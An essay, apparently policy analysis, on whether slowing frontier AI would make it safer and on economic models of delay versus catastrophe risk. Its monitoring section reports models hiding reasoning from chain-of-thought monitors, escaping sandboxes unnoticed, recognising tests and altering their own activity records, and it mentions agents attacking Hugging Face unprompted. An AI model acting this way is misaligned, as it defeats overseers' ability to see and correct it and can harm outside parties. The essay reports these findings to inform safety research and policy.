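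Trump remains president until January 2029 and can veto any bill that slows AI development. Most bills need the support of 60 of the 100 senators to pass the Senate, and Congress can override a veto only with two-thirds of both chambers. Trump's executive orders and the voluntary accord with the companies also stay in place.

Most of the winners did not promise to slow frontier AI either. James Talarico, the new Democratic senator from Texas, wants to end a state tax exemption for data centres that may cost about $3.3 billion. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate in Michigan, supported a local moratorium and federal regulation of the industry, and linked data centres to the cost of living. Those promises could make computing more expensive, but senators could keep them without voting on how fast companies may train new models.

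## Would extra time make advanced AI safer?

Extra time would probably make advanced AI safer if researchers used it well, but nobody knows how much would be enough. The safety argument for a slowdown has four steps:

1. Developers are making frontier models more capable faster than anyone is learning to align and oversee them.
2. AI R&D automation widens this gap.
3. Researchers could use extra time to narrow it.
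4. Slowing frontier development would therefore make a catastrophe less likely.

The conclusion also assumes that a slowdown would not create dangers that cancel out the gain, such as a sudden jump in capabilities when it ends.

### Models are becoming harder to monitor

Developers often use one AI model to monitor another. The monitor reviews the other model's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts. If the model writes down a plan to cheat, the monitor can stop it early.

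In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) drew on 25 expert interviews to examine how this oversight might weaken. By December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models monitorable were getting worse, "some faster than we anticipated".

One test measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. For earlier models, the limit was six minutes. A model that can solve such problems without written working could also make plans that never appear in its chain of thought. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of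 their reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

In another test, models tried to escape from simulated sandboxes, isolated environments that limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The figure for a newer model, which AISI identifies only by a code name, was 32 per cent. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

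Models also increasingly recognise tests. In one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96 per cent of runs. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, the result is poor evidence of how it will behave in use. This complicates any slowdown meant to end once models pass their tests.

The companies report the same trend, even though it reflects badly on them. According to 凤凰网, Google DeepMind acknowledged that its Gemini 4 Argon was harder to monitor than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a marked decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's agents had also tried to alter their own activity records, but their chains of thought remained transparent in those cases. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

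Some of the decline seems to come from progress itself. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that the better a model predicts text after its initial training, the better it reasons without writing anything down. Later training by trial and error or on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning shows. OpenAI's researchers call these abilities imperfect measures of monitorability but expect the problem to grow as models become more intelligent. If they are right, a slowdown would keep monitors effective for longer, which would help a little even if safety researchers discovered nothing.

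### How far alignment training carries over

Monitoring would matter less if developers could rely on a model to behave well in situations it was not trained for. Anthropic's results on this are mixed. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. When they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training a model on cases like those in the test also improved its score, but did not improve its behaviour in separate audits.

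Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, was less hopeful in December, writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. One of Amodei's two reasons for slowing down is the July incident, in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face without anyone asking them to. He fears that equally misaligned but more capable agents could do catastrophic damage.

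AISI's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* describes the gap as "growing fast". Capability and safety have no common scale, so nobody can measure the gap directly. But if models become more capable while monitors become less able to catch them, the gap is growing on any reasonable scale. The evidence that it is growing is good for monitoring and weaker for alignment, where researchers have found at least one kind of training that carries over.

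### AI research is speeding up

The best recent evidence on AI R&D automation comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested research taste, the ability to choose good experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. It used eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent, the same one in every attempt, wrote the code and ran it on a single Nvidia H100 chip. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the study compared 20 AI models with the best human attempt at each problem.

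Each model's score depends on how much computing time it needed to match a human expert's result. A model that takes 20 hours to match what the expert did in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It cost $282 per attempt, while the human experts cost $9,123 including pay. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and has doubled every three months since then.

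When Jaffe and Sherburn put the new trend into an existing forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation, and their other results are good reasons for caution:

- The models' final scores, ignoring computing time, have doubled only every 14.6 months and show no acceleration. Models have become much quicker at reaching a good result without improving on it at the same rate.
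- None of the 540 submissions they classified contained a truly new idea. The human experts' submissions did not either, however, so 40 hours on one chip may simply be too little for invention.
- When they hid the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of two models roughly halved, though with so few problems this could be chance.

AI is therefore already good at one part of AI research. Whether that widens the gap depends on how much AI also speeds up safety research. Safety researchers can use the same models, but the models may help them less, because it is much harder to score whether a model would behave well if it gained access to a power grid than to measure whether a new training method makes it better at mathematics.

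*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement by asking models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. On 92 pairs, Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers agreed with one another about 77 per cent of the time. This is fairly weak evidence, because the proposal experts prefer may not be the one that would have worked, and there is no matching test with proposals for making models more capable.

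Safety work would fall behind even if AI sped it up only moderately less than model development. Suppose AI cuts the time needed to build a new generation of models to three months, but the time needed to align and test one only to six. In a year, a company would build four generations and finish the safety work on two. A six-month pause would let its safety researchers finish one more, but the backlog would start growing again as soon as the pause ended. A limit of one generation every six months would stop the backlog from growing. The "speed limits" that Amodei proposed in November are closer to this kind of limit than to a pause.

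### What researchers could do with the time

Amodei thinks pausing AI "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have said how to use the extra time. The models of that year could barely act as agents and were not capable of much deception. Amodei compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models cheat and deceive, so researchers can learn how such behaviour arises and which training prevents it. He believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

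Researchers have made some progress of this kind. In June, for example, Anthropic quickly trained a filter against the Fable 5 jailbreak. Kutasov and colleagues found a kind of training whose effects carried over to a rather different test. With another year, they could check whether this training works on newer models and in realistic tasks. But a filter against one technique is far from a reliable method for aligning superintelligence, and no one has estimated from data how much risk a year of such work would remove.

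In March 2026, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, made a more general case in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026). He distinguishes three abilities that safe development needs. Safety progress is the ability to build the next level of AI safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to tell how dangerous building it would be. Capability restraint is the ability to hold back when going ahead would be too dangerous.

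Carlsmith argues that capability restraint matters because safety progress takes time, even if AI systems do most of the alignment research. People who reject restraint altogether must either deny that there could ever be too little time or accept disaster in the cases where there is, a position he says amounts to "our plan is to die". This is a strong argument for having the option to slow down, which he calls "building the brakes", but a weaker one for slowing down now, because that depends on the current risk and the downsides of restraint. Carlsmith worries, for example, that international restraint could concentrate power or benefit authoritarian governments.

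Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that campaigns to stop the development of superintelligence, think a year or two of extra time is far too little. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty for a halt lasting "potentially decades". They point out that developers do not write a model's goals into it. Automated training sets billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell from these numbers what the model will do in a new situation. Developers have also failed at easier problems, such as preventing jailbreaks and stopping models from lying to users. The researchers expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a mistake.

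In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, agrees that the slowdown would have to last many years. Lifland does not believe that researchers, even with AI's help, are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence.

Amodei, Scher and Lifland disagree about how hard alignment is and how much risk is acceptable. A year of research that cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20 per cent to 5 per cent would be extremely valuable. Scher and colleagues would still want to wait, since they consider a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable and want the alignment problem solved first. The monitoring results support their claim that developers are not on track, but don't show that the remaining work would take decades. Neither does the failure to stop jailbreaks, because companies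 have mostly worked on that problem while rushing to release the next model.

### Does safety research need stronger models?

The best objection to an early slowdown is that researchers may run out of useful things to study if companies stop building stronger models. They learn about deception by studying models that can deceive. Amodei makes a similar complaint about 2023. Researchers would also miss out on stronger AI assistants. Carlsmith considers automated alignment research important because human researchers are too few and too slow.

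For now, researchers have plenty to study in existing models. They cannot reliably tell what GPT-6 Astra is planning when it does not write out its reasoning, or why only some training carries over to new situations. During a pause on training stronger models, they could still work on both questions, probably with more chips.

The objection becomes more serious the longer a pause lasts. After ten years, researchers might understand the models of 2026 thoroughly but know little about the behavior of much stronger ones. Pacing avoids most of this problem because it lets developers take one limited step at a time and study the result. However, if Scher and colleagues are right that the hardest problems appear only in systems too dangerous to build, practice on weaker models cannot fully prepare anyone for them. Researchers would then need theory good enough to predict how those systems would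 behave.

### Hardware overhang

Critics also warn that a pause would build up a hardware overhang, a stock of unused chips or methods that allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. Suppose a company trains one large model a year and triples the training compute each time, starting from 10²⁶ FLOP. A two-year pause cancels the models planned for years 1 and 2, but the company keeps buying chips. The table shows the training compute for each year's model in units of 10²⁶ FLOP.

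| Year | No pause | Pause, no limit afterwards | Pause, then at most three times more each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | none | none |
| 2 | 9 | none | none |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 3 |
| 4 | 81 | 81 | 9 |

If no limit follows the pause, the company catches up fully in year 3 by increasing training compute 27 times in a single step, instead of three times in each of three steps. It has no intermediate models in which to notice a problem while it is still small. If researchers learned little during the two-year pause, this could be more dangerous than not pausing. Better methods would make the jump bigger. If they made each operation three times as effective by year 3, the new model would be equivalent to one trained with 81 times the compute of the last.

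But limiting the size of the steps after the pause is a straightforward remedy for the overhang. In the table's last column, the company is still two years behind the no-pause schedule in year 4. Companies would probably also buy fewer chips if they could not train on them. If computing power grew by only 50% in each year of the pause and then tripled, the jump in year 3 would be about sevenfold instead of 27-fold.

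Such a limit would be hard to enforce when it mattered most, because every company would have idle chips and fear that a rival was about to use its own. Methods are even harder to restrict. Carlsmith notes that algorithmic research is much harder to monitor than chips, so any computing power that escapes the restrictions becomes more potent over time. This makes very long pauses less stable, but it matters less for pacing, under which companies use most of their new chips and methods as they arrive.

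### Could the time go to waste?

Developers might spend a pause improving products or planning training runs to start as soon as it ended, instead of working on safety, and governments might spend it arguing about what to do. The 2023 call for a pause doesn't show how they would use the time, because no leading company paused.

A pause with a fixed end date is especially at risk of being wasted, because it ends whether or not anyone has done the safety work. Governments could instead let development resume only when developers meet safety conditions, which would give companies a financial reason to invest in safety. Governments would then need a reliable test of whether the conditions had been met, which is harder to design if models can recognise when they are being tested. Evaluators embedded in the companies could help by reporting whether each company was moving staff and computing power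 into safety research.

Safety research also sometimes overlaps with the research that a pause would stop. Developers worked on training models from human ratings partly as an alignment method, and it then helped make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of customers. Carlsmith explains that a simple halt is easier to design than a regime that also permits alignment research and approves further steps once they are safe. Some of the extra time would almost certainly be wasted. The extra time would still be worth having if the rest of it produced better monitoring or training methods, though the benefits lost in the meantime count against it.

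### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject much of how the argument describes the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to transform the world. Companies need time to reorganise around a new technology, and they are slowest where mistakes are most dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to adapt without anyone slowing the research.

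In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to distinguish a salesperson from a fraudster, so they would rely more on email filters and less on safeguards in the model. To guard against loss of control, they would use ordinary engineering methods, such as giving AI systems few permissions and shutting them off when something goes wrong. They also want governments to collect incident reports and protect whistleblowers. They oppose restricting powerful AI to a few developers, partly because society would then depend on those few never failing.

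The American productivity figures so far support the view that AI spreads slowly. But recursive self-improvement would take place inside AI companies, which don't have to wait for hospitals or banks to change how they work. A developer can put a new model to work on its successor the day it finishes training. The argument about slow adoption therefore does little to rule out the danger that most worries Amodei and MIRI.

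Building resilience to advanced AI also takes time. If a new model can find thousands of software flaws, organizations have to patch them on millions of machines, and many hospitals and small companies will be slow to do so. A slowdown would give them more time before the next model arrives. Resilience measures are sensible whether or not governments also slow development, but they would not remedy an irreversible loss of human control. Anyone who thinks such a loss is a realistic possibility has reason to want delay as well as resilience.

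### When a slowdown would help most

How much a delay helps depends heavily on when it comes. A six-month pause in 2023 would have pushed back later models by up to six months, including the ones Amodei now finds so informative. Researchers would therefore have gained little extra time to study those models before the next ones arrived. Governments would have had longer to prepare, which has some value, but they might not have used the time.

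Some writers conclude that a short slowdown should come as late as possible. The blogger Scott Alexander hopes for a global pause lasting decades. If nobody can arrange one, he wants the leading companies that take alignment seriously to stop together at the last moment, for as long as their joint lead over the others lasts (*Against SURA*, 2026). They could then do alignment research with AI systems close to superintelligence. Alexander calls the plan dangerous but sees no better option in that situation.

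A leading AI company's head start may be too short for it to stop and have its models do alignment research. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026) estimates that Anthropic would have less than a month to do this. The company would also have to recognise the last moment at which it could safely stop, when its models would be hardest to monitor and most likely to notice that they were being tested. It would then have to rely on models that may not be aligned to do the alignment research.

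Scher and colleagues would stop before AI can automate AI research, because progress after that point might be too fast to control. Lifland wants a pause on AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious about a deal. Starting early is safer if it is hard to predict when AI will reach the critical point, but the slowdown must then last longer, and companies and voters may lose patience before it has achieved its purpose.

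Faster progress also makes hesitation riskier. Suppose a government takes six months to agree on a slowdown. If research taste doubles every 14 months, as it did before December 2025 by Jaffe and Sherburn's measure, AI systems will be about a third better at choosing experiments by then. If it doubles every three months, they will be four times as good. A government that wants to wait for clearer evidence therefore needs to have evaluators, legal powers and chip records ready, so that it can act within weeks.

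## How can the cost of delay be weighed against the risk of catastrophe?

Published models that weigh AI's benefits against its dangers produce very different results. In one version, a 2 per cent chance of human extinction is too high to accept even in return for rapid economic growth. In another, launching superintelligence would raise the life expectancy of people now alive even if it had a 95 per cent chance of killing everyone. The models differ mainly in which benefits they count and whether they include the option of waiting.

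### A simple model

Suppose success with advanced AI is worth V, a catastrophe is worth nothing, and each year of delay costs c. If p(T) is the chance of catastrophe after a delay of T years, the expected value is

(1 − p(T))V − cT

The benefit of delaying for another year is the resulting fall in the probability of catastrophe, p, multiplied by the value a catastrophe would destroy, V. If a year's delay costs c, it is worthwhile as long as it lowers p by more than c/V.

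If c/V is 1 per cent, each year of delay gives up a hundredth of the value of success. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and halves every year, the first year of waiting lowers it by 10 percentage points, the second by 5, the third by 2.5, the fourth by 1.25 and the fifth by about 0.6. The fifth year's reduction is less than the 1 percentage point needed to justify the delay, so it is best to wait four years and accept the remaining risk of 1.25 per cent. The table shows how the best length of delay changes, always starting from a 20 per cent risk, with the risk remaining at launch in brackets.

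| Share of the risk that each year removes | c/V = 0.1% | c/V = 1% | c/V = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A half | 7 years (0.2%) | 4 years (1.25%) | 2 years (5%) |
| A tenth | 29 years (0.9%) | 7 years (9.6%) | launch at once (20%) |
| A fiftieth | 69 years (5%) | launch at once (20%) | launch at once (20%) |

Slow safety research can thus justify either a very long wait or none, depending on how much is lost with each year of delay. The year-by-year rule also assumes that research achieves the most in its early years. If researchers needed three years to build their tools and then halved the risk in the fourth, the first year would look worthless, yet waiting all four years would gain 10 points and lose only 4.

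### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. In the first model of Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, consumption grows at a rate g while the AI runs, and each year of running it carries a risk δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown by a factor of e^(gT), and the chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT). It is worth running the AI for longer as long as

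δ × v(C) ≤ g, where v(C) = u(C) / (u′(C) × C)

Here C is a person's yearly consumption, u(C) is the wellbeing it brings, and u′(C) is the wellbeing from one more dollar of consumption. So v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is about 6.

Suppose growth is 10 per cent and the risk is 1 per cent a year. The AI should then run until v reaches 10. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises and the gamble eventually stops being worthwhile. How soon depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value:

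- With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. The AI should run for 40 years, which makes people 55 times richer and carries a one-in-three chance of extinction.
- With γ = 2, the AI should run for only 4.5 years. Consumption rises by 57 per cent and the chance of extinction is 4 per cent.

The gap exists because wellbeing has a ceiling when γ = 2. If consumption, C, is 1 today, then with Jones's figures wellbeing is 7 − 1/C. That is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would raise wellbeing by only a sixth.

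The answer also depends heavily on δ, the annual risk. If the risk is 2 per cent a year instead of 1, g/δ is 5, which is below today's v, so the AI should not run at all, whatever γ is. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

The second model treats AI as a single gamble. Everyone dies at once with probability δ, or else the survivors enjoy faster growth and perhaps longer lives. If U₀ is total expected wellbeing without AI and U₁ is the total if AI succeeds, the highest acceptable risk is

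δ* = 1 − U₀/U₁

Without AI, Jones assumes 2 per cent growth and a death rate of 1 per cent a year.

| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Unlimited consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

With γ at 2 or 3, halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk far more than unlimited wealth does. Wealth can raise wellbeing only up to a ceiling, which doesn't limit the gain from living longer. Jones gives each future year about 2 per cent less weight than the one before, 1 per cent for impatience and 1 per cent because the person may have died. Halving the death rate cuts this to 1.5 per cent, which makes the weighted total of future years a third larger. That gain justifies accepting up to a 25 per cent chance of losing everything, even if nobody gets any richer.

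The longevity result assumes that AI would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and nobody has evidence that this would happen. The cutoffs compare launching now with never launching. A 20 per cent risk is below the 29 per cent cutoff, but if five years of work would cut it to 5 per cent, waiting would clearly be better. Jones accepts that delay may be best while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, adds the option to delay to the model, and with corrected code from 2025, some pause is best for certain inputs.

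### What lower risk is worth in money

Two years later, Jones (2025) instead assumed that companies will build advanced AI and asked what society should pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* starts from the $10 million at which American agencies value a life when they assess safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the economy produces per person in a year. Spread over two decades, that comes to at least 5 per cent of GDP annually. Americans accepted a comparable loss during the Covid-19 pandemic, giving up nearly 4 per cent of GDP when faced with a death rate of about 0.3 per cent.

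Jones then models how much spending reduces the risk. In the central case, the risk of extinction is 1 per cent over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the optimal amount to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the decade. Across 10 million runs with randomly drawn inputs, the optimal amount averaged 8.1 per cent, although it was zero in a third of the runs.

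These percentages look much too high for the inputs. In the central case, spending a year's GDP costs $85,000 per person and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $25,000 per person. The model seems to include the full effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one.

The basic valuation does not depend on that part of the model, and it provides a test for a slowdown. Losing 1 per cent of GDP for one year costs about $850 per person, which is worth paying if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least 0.0085 percentage points, or about one in 12,000. If output stayed 1 per cent lower for forty years, the chance would have to fall by about 0.34 points. Both reductions are small compared with the 5 to 10 per cent risk that AI researchers typically give in the survey Jones cites. But the test covers only the income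 a country loses. If a slowdown postponed an economic boom from automated research or a cure for ageing, the loss would be far greater.

### Acemoglu and Lensman on learning before adopting

Waiting can also be worthwhile because it gives people time to learn how dangerous a technology is. Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast of AI's productivity gains is among the lowest, and Todd Lensman model this in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). In their model, every sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to cause a disaster, some sectors that adopted it cannot switch back, and they keep suffering damage that grows with the technology's capabilities.

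A sector should switch once

extra output now > μ × λ × η × loss if a disaster strikes

where μ is the current belief that the technology is dangerous, λ is the yearly chance that a dangerous technology reveals itself, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. In the worked example these start at 20 per cent, 5 per cent and 50 per cent, which multiply to only 0.5 per cent a year. But the loss is enormous because it continues forever. For the most vulnerable sector it equals about 336 years of current output, so 0.5 per cent of it is still more than a year and a half of output.

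Each year without a disaster lowers the estimated probability that the technology is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, that probability falls from 20 per cent to about 8 per cent after twenty years and to about 3 per cent after forty. The safest sectors should adopt the technology first and the riskiest last. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology raises growth by 0.6 percentage points and nearly 60 years if it raises growth by 1.8 percentage points.

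A technology that brings faster growth should spread more slowly, but only if the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. One reason is that the damage would grow faster too. The other is that faster growth puts more of the benefit in the distant future, so a short delay forfeits a smaller share of the total. When the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

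The 60-year figure is very sensitive to its assumptions of 3.8 per cent growth and a 4 per cent discount rate, because the loss depends on the gap between them. Raising growth from 2.6 to 3.8 per cent increases the loss in the most vulnerable sector from 336 years of output to 2,050. A slightly higher discount rate would greatly reduce that loss. The case for gradual adoption is less sensitive to these assumptions than the number of years is.

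Without regulation, companies would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman would correct this with a tax that differs by sector or, where that is impractical, by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until a set date. The EU's rules for high-risk uses are closer to the second remedy than any limit on frontier training is.

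The model assumes that society learns at the same speed however few sectors use the technology. Gans (2024) studies the same question but treats some harms, such as whether AI will replace workers, as hard to assess without real use, so slowing deployment delays learning about the harms as well as the harms themselves. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, adds that if people cannot undo the deployment, they may learn about the harms too late to act.

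Neither kind of learning fits a loss of human control very well. Twenty years without a serious accident is good evidence that a technology is safe if the technology stays the same, but AI companies replace their models every few months. A safe record with this year's model is weaker evidence about next year's, particularly if the new model can do something dangerous that the old one could not.

### Bostrom on the deaths that delay would cause

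The most forceful argument against delay is that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and ageing that kill most of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning about extinction from AI, works through this argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and counts only the interests of people alive today.

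Suppose people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if it succeeds and keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. Launching it then raises life expectancy if

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk of death below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent. Like Jones's cutoffs, these figures compare launching now with never launching.

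Bostrom then allows for waiting. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a success. Waiting pays as long as the risk falls each year by more than

m₀(1 − p) − m₁

This is the c/V of the simple model with deaths as the cost. The factor (1 − p) appears because people who die during the delay might have died in a failed launch anyway. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5 per cent (one in 40) and m₁ at 0.07 per cent (one in 1,400). With a 20 per cent risk, another year must therefore lower it by about 1.9 points. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays:

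| Share of the risk that a year of safety work removes | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | at once | at once | at once | at once |
| 1% | at once | at once | at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Some delay is best in most of these cases, even though the calculation ignores future generations and assumes that success would bring enormously longer lives. For a 20 per cent risk that halves every year, the best delay stays between 1.9 and 2.6 years when Bostrom discounts the future by 3 per cent a year, makes life after success twice as good, or values extra years less as lives get longer. A higher discount rate widens that range only slightly, to 2.7 years if life after success is no better than now and 1.6 years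 if it is twice as good. Amodei hopes to gain about as much time by pacing.

The assumed death rate probably makes these delays too short. A constant 2.5 per cent is the right rate for an average of 40 remaining years only if people of every age are equally likely to die. But most deaths come late in life, and the 62 million people who die each year are about 0.8 per cent of the world's population. The death rate among people now alive would rise gradually as they aged. If the risk starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the same formula with a death rate of 1 per cent gives a delay of more than eight years, instead of eight months. The argument from lives lost to delay is still serious, but over the first few years it is less than half as strong as Bostrom's figures suggest.

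Bostrom advises building the capability quickly, then pausing before deploying it fully ("swift to harbor, slow to berth"), because he expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the real system. In one scenario, safety work lowers the risk at an annual rate of 70 per cent for the first few months, 25 per cent for the next year and 5 per cent for the five years after that. The best pause is then about four months if the initial risk is 5 per cent, 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 per cent, and 6.3 years if it is 80 per cent or more.

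Bostrom chose those rates for illustration. The model also assumes that the danger begins at launch, so developers can build and study a finished superintelligence without any risk of losing control of it. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July, which makes that assumption hard to accept for much stronger systems. If part of the risk comes from training and testing, there is more reason to slow down before superintelligence is built.

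People would also disagree about the right launch date. An 80-year-old with cancer may gain nothing from waiting five years, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait for the risk of catastrophe to fall. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old, sick or poor, favours an earlier launch.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that a launch would gamble with the lives of people who never agreed to it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he doubts that most people would accept even a 1 per cent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent first. The comparison with surgery does not answer this objection, because a patient chooses the surgery and risks only one life. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse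 the paper's focus on existing people all things considered, but thought it could be one part of a more plausible view.

### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. In 2013 Bostrom estimated that lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Each year, 62 million people die. By Bostrom's estimate, a year of delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by less than a millionth of a percentage point, a change far too small to detect.

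There are still reasons not to wait forever. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation during the delay, and a safe superintelligence might help to prevent such a catastrophe. For someone who counts all future people equally, that danger is the main drawback of waiting. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, the delays are roughly those in the first column of the table for the simple model, 7 to 69 years. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder found less reason to wait, concluding that humanity as a whole could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent. People who care only about their own survival should accept a higher risk.

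In Jones's results, giving the future more weight can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. With γ = 2, unlimited wealth and no change in death rates, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, because more is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weighting raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 per cent. Longer lives and a growing population then make the weighted future about eleven times larger, so a one-in-eleven chance of getting it is as good as going without AI. But society would forfeit that whole future only by giving up AI permanently. A ten-year delay would forfeit a small part of it, so the 91 per cent figure is not an argument against a slowdown.

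Discounting means giving later years less weight. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit 23 years away counts half as much as the same benefit today. The effect on the verdict depends on where the main benefit lies:

| Model | Usual result | Effect of giving the future more weight |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, higher incomes only | Accept a few per cent at most (γ of 2 or more) | Accept less risk |
| Jones, longer lives too | Accept 25 to 30 per cent | Accept much more risk, if the alternative is never |
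| Acemoglu and Lensman | Full adoption in 40 to 60 years | Adopt more slowly |
| Bostrom, existing people only | Often wait a few months or years | Launch sooner, because more of the extra centuries count |
| Bostrom's 2013 estimate, all future people | Wait for even a tiny fall in risk | Already gives the future full weight |

In the basic version of Bostrom's model, a 3 per cent discount rate lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years when the risk of catastrophe starts at 20 per cent and falls by a tenth a year. If the risk is 50 per cent and safety work doesn't reduce it, the same discount rate changes the best choice from launching at once to never launching.

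Governments can act without settling how much future people count. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley point out that giving future people full weight would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which democratic governments cannot adopt as policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already calls for spending much more on preventing catastrophes. The test based on the value of a life supports this argument, since it ignores future generations and still sets a low threshold for action.

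### The inputs nobody can measure

Economists can estimate the near-term cost of a slowdown from national accounts, but the starting risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement. The median estimate among surveyed researchers is 5 or 10 per cent, while a worked example by the AI Futures Project uses 75 per cent for a full-speed transition to AI that outperforms top human experts. In Bostrom's table, moving from one end of that range to the other can change the recommendation from launching at once to waiting more than a decade.

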